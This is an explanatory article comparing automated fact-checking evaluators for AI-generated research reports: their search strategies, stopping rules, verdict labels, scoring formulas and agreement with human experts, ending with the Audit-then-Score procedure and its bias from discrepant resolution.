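An invented example shows why evaluator agents need to read sources closely. Suppose a report claims that the battery of the Tarn 12, an electric bus, keeps 90% of its capacity after 4,000 fast charges, and cites a trade magazine that says the same. The magazine's source is an engineering paper, "A fast-charging battery for city buses", whose abstract says that the battery kept 90% of its capacity over 4,000 charging cycles. A table on page seven shows that those cycles used slow overnight charging. With fast charging, the battery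 fell to 90% after only 1,800 cycles. The report and the magazine are therefore both wrong.

A citation check opens the magazine article, finds the same statement and returns "support", as it would for the claim about Norvale's council.

A SAFE-style snippet search for the Tarn 12 battery returns the paper's title, a line from its abstract, and a few websites that repeat the magazine's version. The snippets contain the words "fast-charging", "90%" and "4,000 cycles", so the most likely verdict is "supported". FIRE would probably stop after one search, since nothing in these snippets casts doubt on the claim. A careful model might detect that the abstract doesn't specify the charging speed, but more snippets from the same abstract would not provide it.

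DeepFact-Eval would retrieve the paper. The first summary might repeat the abstract and miss the problem too. But the claim is about fast charging, so a natural follow-up question is what charging speed the 4,000-cycle test used. The answer is in the table, and the verdict becomes "contradicted". DeepResearchEval's agent could reach the same verdict if it opened the paper and read as far as the table. If a paywall left only the abstract available, the right verdict for either system would be "undecided".

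If a second report gives the correct number, 1,800 fast charges, and cites the same magazine article, the shallow methods reject the claim even though it is true.

| Method | "4,000 fast charges" (false) | "1,800 fast charges" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Citation check | Support | Not support |
| Snippet search | Probably supported | Probably not supported |
| Full-document investigation | Contradicted | Supported |

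The example is deliberately favourable to the full-document method, because the decisive detail is deep inside one paper. If the abstract had given the charging speed, a snippet search could have reached the right verdicts with far less work. Full documents also help only if the search finds the right one. An agent that carefully examined the magazine article and three copies of it would still get both claims wrong.

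### Several verdicts on the same claim

Another approach is to repeat an investigation and take a vote. Li and colleagues do this for statements without a citation, after removing those that are common knowledge. Two Google models with web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each look up the statement and judge it three times. The program takes the majority of the six verdicts and records the share of votes as a confidence score. Statements with a citation get only the citation check, so the false claim about the Tarn 12 would pass because the report cited a source for it.

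Voting helps if the six verdicts are wrong for different reasons. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent. Then at least four are right about 90% of the time, at least four are wrong less than 2% of the time, and the vote is tied at three each in the remaining 8% of cases. If the errors always coincide, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single verdict.

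Repeated runs can catch a careless misreading or an unlucky query. They are much less likely to catch an error in the evidence itself, especially if both models belong to the same family and find similar pages. All six runs might retrieve the misleading snippets about the Tarn 12 and vote for the false claim, which would then be recorded with 100% confidence. The vote share is a useful measure of how stable the verdict is across runs, but it is not the probability that the verdict is correct.

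### When to stop

A stopping rule should keep the evaluator from searching for something it has already established, or searching forever for something it can't find. The systems above use one or more of three stopping criteria: a judgment that the evidence is sufficient, a sign that searching has become unproductive, and a hard limit.

While developing FIRE, Xie and colleagues noticed that models kept submitting nearly identical queries, even when told to look for something new. They added a program that measures the similarity of consecutive queries and results, and ends the search if two in a row score above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means practically the same. This cut search costs by about a third without making the verdicts worse. Asking the model for more varied queries didn't help. The rule could end a search too early, since a model may repeat itself because it has run out of ideas,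 while the evidence exists under a different name.

Deciding whether the evidence suffices is harder to get right. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested an agent modelled on FIRE that could give a verdict in the first round or ask for a second round of retrieval with eight passages. It asked for the second round on 16 of 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers have examined, and on 17 of 55 from ClimateCheck, a set of claims about the climate.

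The AVeriTeC results allow a rough check on whether the agent's confidence is a good signal to stop searching. The agent judged 30 of the 63 claims correctly (47.6%) and 33 incorrectly. It was confident enough to stop after the first round on 47 claims. Even if all 16 second-round verdicts were wrong, at least 17 of those 47 first-round verdicts (36%) must also have been wrong. The sample is small, but this error rate is high for a stopping signal.

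Accuracy on the same claims rose to 87.3% when the model was given the correct evidence. Without that evidence, the model often failed to detect that it was missing. More searching doesn't always improve results. The agent did better than a single fixed retrieval on AVeriTeC but slightly worse on ClimateCheck, at 56.4% against 60.0%.

You and colleagues make a related point about groups of judges that stop once they agree or once their answers no longer change. Agreement, stability and sufficient evidence are different signals, and none alone shows that the evaluator's confidence is well calibrated. DeepFact-Eval also uses a language model to judge whether it has enough evidence, so that judgment could fail in the same way, although the agent has usually read much more by then.

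A hard limit guarantees that the investigation ends, but reaching it shows only that the agent has used up its budget. The natural verdict is then "undecided", unless the evidence collected so far settles the claim. FIRE can't return this verdict because its only labels are true and false.

### Labels, and why "undecided" is not "false"

The evaluators use different sets of labels:

| Evaluator | Labels |
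|---|---|
| SAFE | Supported, not supported, irrelevant |
| FIRE | True, false |
| DREAM's factuality module | Supported, partially supported, contradicted, unverifiable |
| DeepResearchEval's agent | Right, wrong, unknown |
| DeepFact-Eval | Supported, inconclusive, contradictory |

Huang and colleagues give the most careful definitions, with rules for combining the parts of a sentence and for how strong the evidence must be. A supported sentence must follow validly from its sources, and no equally or more credible source may contradict any part of it. A contradictory sentence has a part that a reliable source refutes and that no equally strong evidence supports. A sentence with no such part is inconclusive if evidence is missing or conflicts without a clear resolution. Sentences with nothing to verify, such as research questions or headings, get no verdict.

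These definitions require the evaluator to weigh sources against each other. One website that agrees with the claim is not enough if a better source disagrees. In one example, a report stated that 75% of American participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The expert labelled the sentence contradictory after finding that the trial was still running and that the cited press release didn't mention it. A quick search could easily have turned up apparent support, because other studies had found similar preferences.

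Another report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. An expert found that recent reviews described the method as promising but did not establish that it was better than the alternatives, so the claim was labeled "inconclusive". The opposite claim, that reinforcement learning is not the most promising approach, would get the same label, because the reviews don't establish that either. If lack of support made a claim false, both claims would be false, which is impossible.

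The distinction also affects what a reader should do next. A contradicted claim needs correcting, but an undecided claim may be true, and the missing evidence may be in a paywalled journal, an internal document or a language in which the evaluator didn't search. The author could add a source, soften the wording or remove the claim. If a system reports both kinds as "not supported", as SAFE does, the reader has to work out which it is.

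The labels are harder to apply when the evaluator can confirm only part of a sentence. Suppose a report states that a bus has a range of 310 kilometres and costs €400,000, and the evaluator confirms the range but finds a different price. DREAM would probably return "partially supported", while DeepFact-Eval would return "contradictory" and DeepResearchEval's agent "wrong". If the evaluator confirms the range but finds no price at all, DeepFact-Eval should return "inconclusive" and DeepResearchEval's agent "unknown".

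The agent doesn't always follow its own rule. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a statement said that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography machines and went on to mass-produce 5-nanometre chips. The agent confirmed the first half but found only forecasts and no reliable confirmation for the second. Its instructions call for "unknown" in that case, but it returned "wrong" on the grounds that the statement mixed a verified fact with an unverified one. The count of wrong statements can therefore include some that the agent merely failed to confirm.

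Researchers often merge labels when testing evaluators so that they can compare systems that use different labels. Huang and colleagues combined "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". Xie and colleagues removed the claims labelled "not supported" from two of their four datasets and counted partially supported claims as true. This left their evaluator, FIRE, with only two labels, but it also removed cases in which an evaluator should report that it can't decide, and research reports contain many such cases.

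### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is the share of right statements. Wang and colleagues define it as:

ratio = number of right statements / number of checked statements

Undecided statements stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as wrong ones do. DREAM leaves them out and gives half a point for partial support:

factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

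Suppose an evaluator checks 20 claims and finds 12 supported, 3 contradicted and 5 undecided. The first formula includes the undecided claims in the denominator and gives 12/20, or 60%. The second excludes them and gives 12/15, or 80%.

Each formula has a weakness. The ratio penalises a report for true statements that are hard to look up, so a specialised report might score lower than a superficial one with the same number of errors. DREAM's formula gives a report 100% even if only one of its 30 claims is supported and the other 29 are unverifiable. It is safer to publish the number of claims under each label next to the score, as Wang and colleagues do.

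Neither formula rewards a report for containing more information. An answer with three safe facts can score 100%, while a detailed one with 60 correct facts and five errors scores less. Wei and colleagues designed a score called F1 at K to deal with this. K is the number of supported facts that a reader would want from an answer, and the person running the evaluation chooses it. If S is the number of supported facts and N the number of unsupported ones, leaving aside irrelevant facts, then:

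precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = S / K, but never more than 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If S is zero, the score is zero. The following table applies the formulas to three invented reports.

| Report | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1 at 40 | F1 at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Medium | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
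| Long | 120 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For the short report with K = 40, recall is 20/40, or 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.62. The short report has the highest precision but does not get the highest score because it contains too few facts. Recall stops increasing once a report has K supported facts, so at K = 40 the long report gains no recall from its extra length, and its 80 unsupported facts lower its precision.

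At K = 100 the long report overtakes the medium one, although no verdict has changed. A ranking based on F1 at K therefore depends partly on how much detail the evaluator's designer thinks a reader wants. The name "recall" also overstates what the second quantity measures, which is the number of supported facts relevant to the question, relative to K. An answer could reach full recall at K = 40 by giving 40 minor details about a bus's interior, without ever mentioning the range.

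## Agreement with human raters

Researchers usually validate an evaluator by having people judge the same claims and measuring how often their verdicts match the evaluator's. This is much easier than establishing whether every claim is true, but it uses the human verdicts as the standard. That makes sense only if people are more accurate than the evaluator, and the first large study gave reason to doubt that they are.

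### SAFE and the crowd workers

In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues tested SAFE, the evaluator that judges facts from search snippets, on 16,011 facts from the FActScore biographies. Crowd workers had already labelled these facts, and SAFE gave the same label to 72.0% of them.

Some of these matches are luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

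kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If SAFE and the workers each called 60% of the facts supported, they would match by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, and kappa would be about 0.42. The assumed 60% is about the middle of the range that Min and colleagues found for different systems.

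That agreement rate would be mediocre on its own, but when Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. That was about four times as often as the workers, which implies that the workers were right in about 19 and neither was right in about five. If the sample is representative and every matching label is correct, SAFE was right on about 93% of all the facts and the workers on about 77%.

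The comparison may have been a little unfair to the workers, who checked the facts against Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web with Google. A worker who marked a true fact as unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention it had followed the instructions, but would be judged wrong if the re-examination counted evidence from other sites.

SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than human checking, which had cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. At that ratio, SAFE would cost under 20 cents per biography.

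### Four experts and 80 statements

Wang and colleagues ran a much smaller version of this study on research reports in January 2026. Four experts labelled 80 statements. After the researchers merged "wrong" and "unknown" into one negative label, the experts' labels matched the DeepResearchEval agent's 73% of the time. An expert assisted by the model GPT-5.2 then re-annotated 20 disagreements and sided with the agent in 14 of them (70%).

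These numbers are slightly inconsistent. An agreement rate of 73% on 80 statements means 58 matches and 22 disagreements, not 20, but the difference hardly affects the result. If every label on which the two sides agreed is right, the agent's accuracy is 73 + 27 × 0.7, or about 92%, and the experts' is 73 + 27 × 0.3, or about 81%. With 20 disagreements, the figures are 92.5% and 82.5%.

Nobody checked the labels on which the agent and the experts agreed. Both could have accepted a false statement after finding the same outdated page. If one in ten of these agreed labels were wrong, the agent's accuracy would drop to about 85% and the experts' to about 74%. The gap of 11 percentage points would remain, because a shared mistake lowers both figures equally. Re-examining disagreements alone can therefore show which side is more accurate, but it gives only an upper limit on each side's accuracy.

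Even the gap is uncertain with so few statements. The agreement rate has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 83%. The margin for the agent's 14 wins out of 20 is about 20 points. If the agent and the experts were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the agent would still win at least 14 of 20 about 6% of the time. Chance alone would be much less likely to produce SAFE's 76 wins out of 100.

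The referee, GPT-5.2, wasn't fully independent either. It comes from the same developer as GPT-5-mini, the model behind the agent, so the two may tend to accept the same arguments.

Wang and colleagues published five of the disagreements, and in all five the expert had accepted a statement that the agent had not. One statement gave the training time of the AI model DeepSeek V3 as "2,788M" GPU hours. The source gives 2.788M, so the statement was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the expert missed the error. Another statement put the price of a basic AI system for sorting patients by urgency at $50,000 to $200,000. The agent found a page with exactly that range but considered it too weak a source and returned "unknown". The referee sided with the expert. This disagreement was about how good a source has to be, but it lowers the agreement rate as much as a misread number does.

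### Short answers with a key

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested an evaluator called SAGE on short answers to factual questions. SAGE writes a search query, summarises the top three snippets, checks whether they support the answer, and uses the result to write a better query. After three rounds it returns "true" or "false".

Three graduate researchers labelled 1,800 answers from three language models. Half were answers to AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and half to HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. The following table gives the kappa between each judge and the researchers' majority label, for answers written by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was also the only judge in every row except the third, where it voted with two other models.

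| Method | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search, one verdict | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No search, majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| No search, majority of three models | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, verdict directly from snippets | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| One round of SAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of SAGE | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search improved agreement more than either kind of voting, and further rounds of search improved it again, especially on the ambiguous questions. Without search, the judges tended to accept the answers they were shown. GPT-3.5 passed 81% of its own AmbigQA answers when it judged from memory and 64% when it used SAGE. GPT-4 passed 67% when it compared them with the stored answers.

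When Badshah and colleagues replaced their usual search engine, Serper, with Tavily, the kappa for three rounds on AmbigQA fell from 0.91 to 0.70. An agreement figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, procedure and search engine, and may not hold if one of them changes. Adding a fourth round also made the verdicts worse, apparently because redundant and irrelevant material piled up.

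Badshah and colleagues describe SAGE's agreement with people as "substantial to perfect". That seems generous for HotpotQA, where kappa was only 0.56 when GPT-4o-mini judged GPT-3.5's answers. SAGE is cheap at about 0.4 cents per answer, but it takes about 26 seconds, compared with under two seconds for a judge without search.

The human labels are stronger here than in the previous two studies because the researchers saw the dataset's stored answer next to each response and judged the response mainly against it, although they could also look things up. They agreed with one another on 97% to 98% of the answers, which is unsurprising since they all saw the same stored answers. The study therefore mainly shows that SAGE can often find a stored answer by searching. This is useful evidence about the search procedure, but the claims in a research report have no stored answers to check against,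 and many are harder to settle than a trivia question.

Badshah and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. SAGE reasoned badly from accurate evidence in 32 cases, misunderstood the question in 23, and had incomplete evidence in 15. It relied on false memories in 13 and handled conflicting sources badly in seven. These categories cover only 90 of the 100 cases. Classifying the cases this way also assumes that the human majority was right, but Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that people were wrong in most disagreements. An answer key makes that assumption safer, but its answers can be out of date, and an evaluator that found the current answer would then be marked wrong.

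### Five agentic judges on shared benchmarks

So far the evidence favours evaluators that search. The main contrary evidence comes from You and colleagues, who compared five agentic judges with three fixed-context judges trained to reason before they score. All eight had to pick the better of two answers on three benchmarks. RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs of answers on chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors when the answers vary in style, and JudgeBench has 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Random guessing would score about 50%.

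| Judge | Type | Can search the web | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | No | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | No | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agentic | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| RRM | Fixed-context | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
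| RM-R1 | Fixed-context | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | Fixed-context | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

Agentic judges took the top two places on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge came first, but the other four agentic judges scored below every fixed-context judge. On JudgeBench, two fixed-context judges narrowly beat TIR-Judge, and the other agentic judges did about as well as guessing or worse.

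You et al. reply that these benchmarks only partly capture evidence-seeking, since their pairs are fixed and training on preferences and reasoning prepares a model well for them. This point has some merit, as a search can't reveal that people preferred one chat response for its tone. The table also contains little evidence about searching, because TIR-Judge, the best of the five, runs code, and Multi-Agent Verification has several models check different aspects of an answer without outside tools.

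The reply works less well for JudgeBench, which You and colleagues themselves describe as using objective correctness. On its knowledge questions, where looking things up ought to help most, the three judges with web search scored 47.0, 41.6 and 54.8, while the three fixed-context judges scored between 64.3 and 67.5. This doesn't show that searching hurts, because the judges use different underlying models and only some had special training for the task. The judges with search may have scored lower because their models were weaker.

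A fairer test compares the same model with and without tools. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using a fact-checking tool adapted from SAFE and tools that run code. They generated pairs of long factual answers and put errors into one answer of each pair, so the correct choice was known. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. On chat and safety pairs from RewardBench, the tools made little difference and at worst lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The agent sometimes checked facts in pairs where the better response was the one that refused a dangerous request.

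These results support a narrower version of the reply. Searching helps when the choice depends on a fact that the judge would otherwise get wrong, so a benchmark with few such cases will show little benefit. But Findeis and colleagues also tried a prompt that had the model write its own answer before comparing the two responses. This raised GPT-4o's score to 78% without any tools, and adding the tools raised it only to 80%. A better prompt therefore provided most of the apparent benefit of searching. The model may have already known many of these facts, in which case the gain from searching could be larger for a report on recent events. Comparisons between agentic and fixed-context judges should still use the strongest available prompt for both.

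### When the evaluator may be better than the rater

Findeis and colleagues also gave their pairs to three people without special expertise. On average, these people called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose correctly in 76.8% of the rest. The best agents did better, so grading them by their agreement with these people would make little sense, because the agent would be right in some of the disagreements.

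Agreement with human raters can be misleading. Suppose every claim is either true or false and the raters label 80% of them correctly.

| Evaluator | Its accuracy | Its agreement with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 80% |
| Makes mistakes independently of the raters | 90% | 74% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes as the raters | 80% | 100% |

If human raters misjudge 20% of claims, an evaluator that judges every claim correctly will agree with them on at most 80%, while one that copies their mistakes will agree on 100%. A developer who tuned a system for agreement would therefore prefer the less accurate evaluator, and would be training the system to miss the same errors that people miss, such as figures that are off by a factor of a thousand.

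Agreement is still informative when the raters are clearly more accurate than the evaluator, as they probably were in the SAGE study, where they had an answer key. A kappa near zero is also informative, because it means that the evaluator, the raters or the instructions have a serious problem. But an intermediate figure such as Wang and colleagues' 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the raters are. If the raters' mistakes are independent of the evaluator's, 73% agreement implies that the evaluator is right about 76% of the time when the raters label 95% of statements correctly, and about 88% of the time when they label only 80% correctly.

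## How accurate the experts are, and answer keys that can be revised

The accuracy of human raters is usually unknown, because measuring it requires claims whose correct labels are certain. Huang and colleagues made such claims while building DeepFact-Bench, a test set for evaluators of research reports, and used them to measure how often specialists label claims correctly. The specialists did so badly that the team stopped treating specialist labels as final and let AI agents dispute them.

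### Specialists and hidden test claims

The specialists were doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, all with first-author publications and reviewing experience in their area. Huang and colleagues preferred students because faculty members in a pilot study had paid less attention to detail. Each specialist wrote six research questions in their own field. Three deep research systems answered the questions, and the specialist picked the one report from each system that they felt most confident about checking. The test set covers 15 reports, which at three per person implies only five specialists.

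Each claim had only one labeller because, in the pilot, a second labeller from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Even within language model research, someone who worked on reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate when checking a report about document retrieval.

About a quarter of the claims in each batch were known-answer claims, whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The researchers hid these among the other claims to test the specialists. The specialists knew that the batches contained tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which claims were the tests.

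To make an unsupported claim, Huang and colleagues took a sentence from a report and introduced the kind of error that research agents commonly make. Some edits misattributed evidence. In a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped two papers so that each was credited with the other's finding. Other edits distorted the evidence, as when "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one per 300. Others overstated a conclusion. One report described persistence as one of several factors associated with language learners' listening scores, and the edited sentence called it the primary factor. This method needs little expertise, because the researchers only have to confirm that their edit made the sentence wrong.

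Labels on supported claims are harder to guarantee. Huang and colleagues chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic, had a language model check the cited source, and then checked it themselves. A few labels could still be wrong because this only checks claims against their citations. But when the specialists later saw the known-answer claims and how the researchers had made them, they agreed with 99.3% of the labels, so faulty labels can't explain much of the result.

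Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence.

### What the 60.8% measures

The final test set has 143 known-answer claims, 120 with planted errors and 23 supported, so the ratio of supported to unsupported claims is about one to five instead of the intended one to four. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would score 84%, well above the specialists.

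The headline figure therefore mostly measures how many planted errors the specialists caught. They labelled 87 of the 143 claims correctly, but Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two kinds of claim. The table below shows what the total implies under three assumptions about the supported claims. The last column applies the same two accuracy rates to a set in which 27% of claims are unsupported, the share Huang and colleagues found in the test set after leaving out the planted errors.

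| Supported claims labelled correctly (assumed) | Planted errors caught | Accuracy if 27% of claims were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 23 of 23 | 64 of 120 (53%) | 87% |
| 20 of 23 | 67 of 120 (56%) | 79% |
| 15 of 23 | 72 of 120 (60%) | 64% |

The same specialists could thus be 79% or even 87% accurate on a more natural mix of claims, if natural errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones. The middle row is close to the 81% that Wang and colleagues' re-annotation implied for their experts. This study therefore doesn't show that experts misjudge four in ten claims in an ordinary report. The number in the middle column is more worrying, because even if the specialists got every supported claim wrong, they would have caught only 87 of the 120 planted errors. They therefore missed more than a quarter of the planted errors, and perhaps nearly half.

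The margin of error is about eight percentage points if one treats the claims as independent, and probably larger, since so few people did the labelling. Building the whole test set took more than 400 hours of expert work, and the first round of labelling accounted for 65.5% of the effort. This suggests an average of 25 minutes or less per claim, although a difficult one can take hours. Attention also declined over long sessions. The result therefore reflects how specialists perform when working through a long list at a realistic pace. They might do better with an afternoon for each claim, but few test sets could allow that much time.

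### Letting agents dispute the labels

Correcting an answer key after publication is no longer unusual. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that researchers soon audited and revised as HLE-Verified. Huang and colleagues make revision part of the scoring itself, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. Each claim in the test set has a current label and a written rationale for it. When someone wants to score a new agent, the procedure runs as follows:

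1. The agent gives a verdict on every claim.
2. Wherever its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict as a challenge, with evidence and a rationale.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or another agent, compares the new rationale with the existing one and accepts the challenge only if the new one has better evidence or reasoning.
4. The accepted challenges replace the old labels and rationales, which creates a new version of the test set.
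5. The agent receives its score against the new version.

An agent that finds a mistake in the answer key can gain the point by convincing the auditor, whereas in an ordinary test it would lose the point.

Huang and colleagues ran three rounds of audits. The original specialists were the auditors in every round, and each round used a stronger agent than the last. The first agent was SmolAgents, an open-source system in which a main agent can send a second one to search the web. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own evaluator. The researchers told the specialists that both the agents' verdicts and the specialists' own contained mistakes, but not how good each agent was.

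| Round | Agent | Specialists' accuracy on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The largest improvement came from the first and weakest agent. Even the last gain, from round 2 to round 3, is unlikely to be due to chance in which reports were sampled. Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 15 reports at random and estimated this gain at 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 7.9.

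Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are "better auditors than one-shot labelers". Amazon Science's plain-language account of the project, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, offers a plausible reason. An expert who labels from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two finished cases.

The breakdown of the specialists' decisions on the known-answer claims, which matches the first audit round, shows that they did more than copy a better labeller.

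| Specialist at first | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The agent's accuracy was about 73%, calculated by adding up the rows in which it was right. The specialists were 61% accurate alone and 80% accurate after the audit, so specialists working with the agent did better than either did alone. Specialists accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and it misled them in only 4 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong.

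These figures don't show how much the agent's arguments helped. A dispute also prompts the specialist to recheck the claim, and Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that rechecked claims without seeing an agent's arguments. Rechecking alone might have produced some of the 32 corrections.

In the 11.2% of cases where both were wrong, the agent and the specialist gave the same answer, so there was no dispute to audit and none of the 16 labels changed. Even a perfect auditor could not have raised the labels' accuracy above 88.8% in that round. Later agents can expose these errors only if they disagree with the existing labels.

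### Cheaper audits and agents as auditors

The later rounds took much less work. The number of claims needing expert attention fell from 621 to 182, and the average time per claim in the last two rounds was about 30% of the initial average. Huang and colleagues attribute this to fewer disputes and to the specialists' growing familiarity with the reports and evidence. However, a specialist who had come to trust the agents would also work faster. The breakdown of decisions would help distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues published it for only one round.

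Auditing only some of the disputes would save more. Huang and colleagues replayed the three rounds, sending a random share of disputes to the auditor and leaving the label unchanged in the rest. With three quarters of the disputes audited, accuracy after the third round was 89.5%, compared with 90.9% for a full audit. With one quarter audited, it was 76.2%. They also tried accepting a change only if both an agent and the specialist approved it. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in round 2 but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in round 3, because the stricter rule blocked some good corrections along with the bad ones.

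Replacing the human auditor with an agent would save the most labor. To test whether this could work, Huang and colleagues had the three agents label the claims independently and then audit one another. In every pairing, the audit made the audited agent's labels more accurate. A strong agent auditing a weak one could achieve this just by keeping its own answers. The result for the two versions of DeepFact-Eval is more meaningful, because they produced better labels by auditing each other than either did alone.

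It made little difference which agent did the auditing. SmolAgents auditing the strongest agent did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues infer that the available evidence limits the result more than the auditor's skill does. This fits the arithmetic of the procedure:

accuracy after the audit = share both get right + share disputed × share of disputes resolved correctly

This total is the same in either direction if both agents resolve disputes equally well. Its upper limit is also the same, because neither agent can fix an error they share. This limit matters more when the auditors are agents than when they are people. All three agents ran on OpenAI models, and two were the same system with different models, so they may share more mistakes with each other than with a specialist.

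### Re-examining older test sets

If specialists mislabel claims this often, published test sets probably contain wrong labels too. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on three of these test sets and examined the cases where it disagreed with their answer keys.

SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts that support or refute them. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, for an initial accuracy of 84.6%. In 12 of these cases, the researchers decided that the abstract didn't justify the label. For example, the answer key marked the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer as true. The abstract reported no convincing link between breast cancer and common variants of the gene, but also a rare mutation that was more frequent among patients.

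Experts then compared the arguments about the remaining 17 labels without knowing which came from the agent. They sided with the agent on four and with the key on six, and couldn't decide on the other seven. Huang and colleagues applied the agent's 40% success rate in the ten decided cases to all 17, which gives it about seven more correct verdicts. They also counted all 12 unjustified labels in its favour, for a total of 178 correct verdicts out of 188, or 94.7%.

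This estimate is generous, because an abstract that fails to justify a label doesn't prove that the opposite label is right, although the agent was clearly right in some cases. If the agent gets credit only for the four disputes it won in the blind comparison, its accuracy is 86.7%.

The re-examination of Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers, is weaker still. The agent disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and re-examining these cases raised its estimated accuracy from 82.0% to 93.0%. Huang and colleagues judged the cases themselves, and the answer key contains no rationales to check their judgments against. They attribute 32 of the 36 disagreements to faults in the test set, such as subjective or ambiguous claims. One such claim is that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s. But crediting the agent with 32 more correct verdicts would give 98%, not 93%,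 and they don't explain the difference.

The best evidence of incorrect labels comes from ExpertQA, a set of expert questions with answers from language models. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 ExpertQA labels. The researchers set aside 14 of those sentences because they had nothing to verify, such as advice to narrow down a question. Experts then relabeled 30 of the other 76 without seeing the original label or the agent's verdict, and they agreed with the agent's verdict on 28. The experts could use search engines and language models, so some may have found the same evidence in much the same way as the agent, but that probably doesn't fully explain such high agreement.

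In other test sets, the key may be wrong far less often when models disagree with it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity tests, using an automatic verifier to consult sources on 998 questions where models had converged on an answer other than the official one. The verifier judged the official answer right in 65.4% of these cases and wrong in 23.8%, with most of the rest uncertain. Two people reviewed 50 of the verifier's decisions and confirmed 46. When models disagree with a label, it is worth checking, but their disagreement alone is weak grounds for changing it.

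### Why auditing only disagreements favours the agent

Audit-then-Score can raise the score of the agent under test but never lower it. Suppose an agent matches the current label on 70 of 100 claims and challenges the other 30. If the auditor rejects every challenge, the score stays at 70%. If the auditor accepts 15, the score rises to 85%. Nobody re-examines the 70 claims on which the agent and the label agree, so the agent can't lose those points.

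Medical researchers have long called this practice "discrepant resolution". They compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one, and use a third test to settle only the cases in which the two differ. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against using the revised results to estimate a test's accuracy, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates why with results from 220 people. The new and old tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The third test agrees with the new one in eight of the nine remaining cases, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agree, so the new test is actually right about 212 people, or 96.4%. A later review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also notes that researchers typically advise against the method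 because its estimates are biased.

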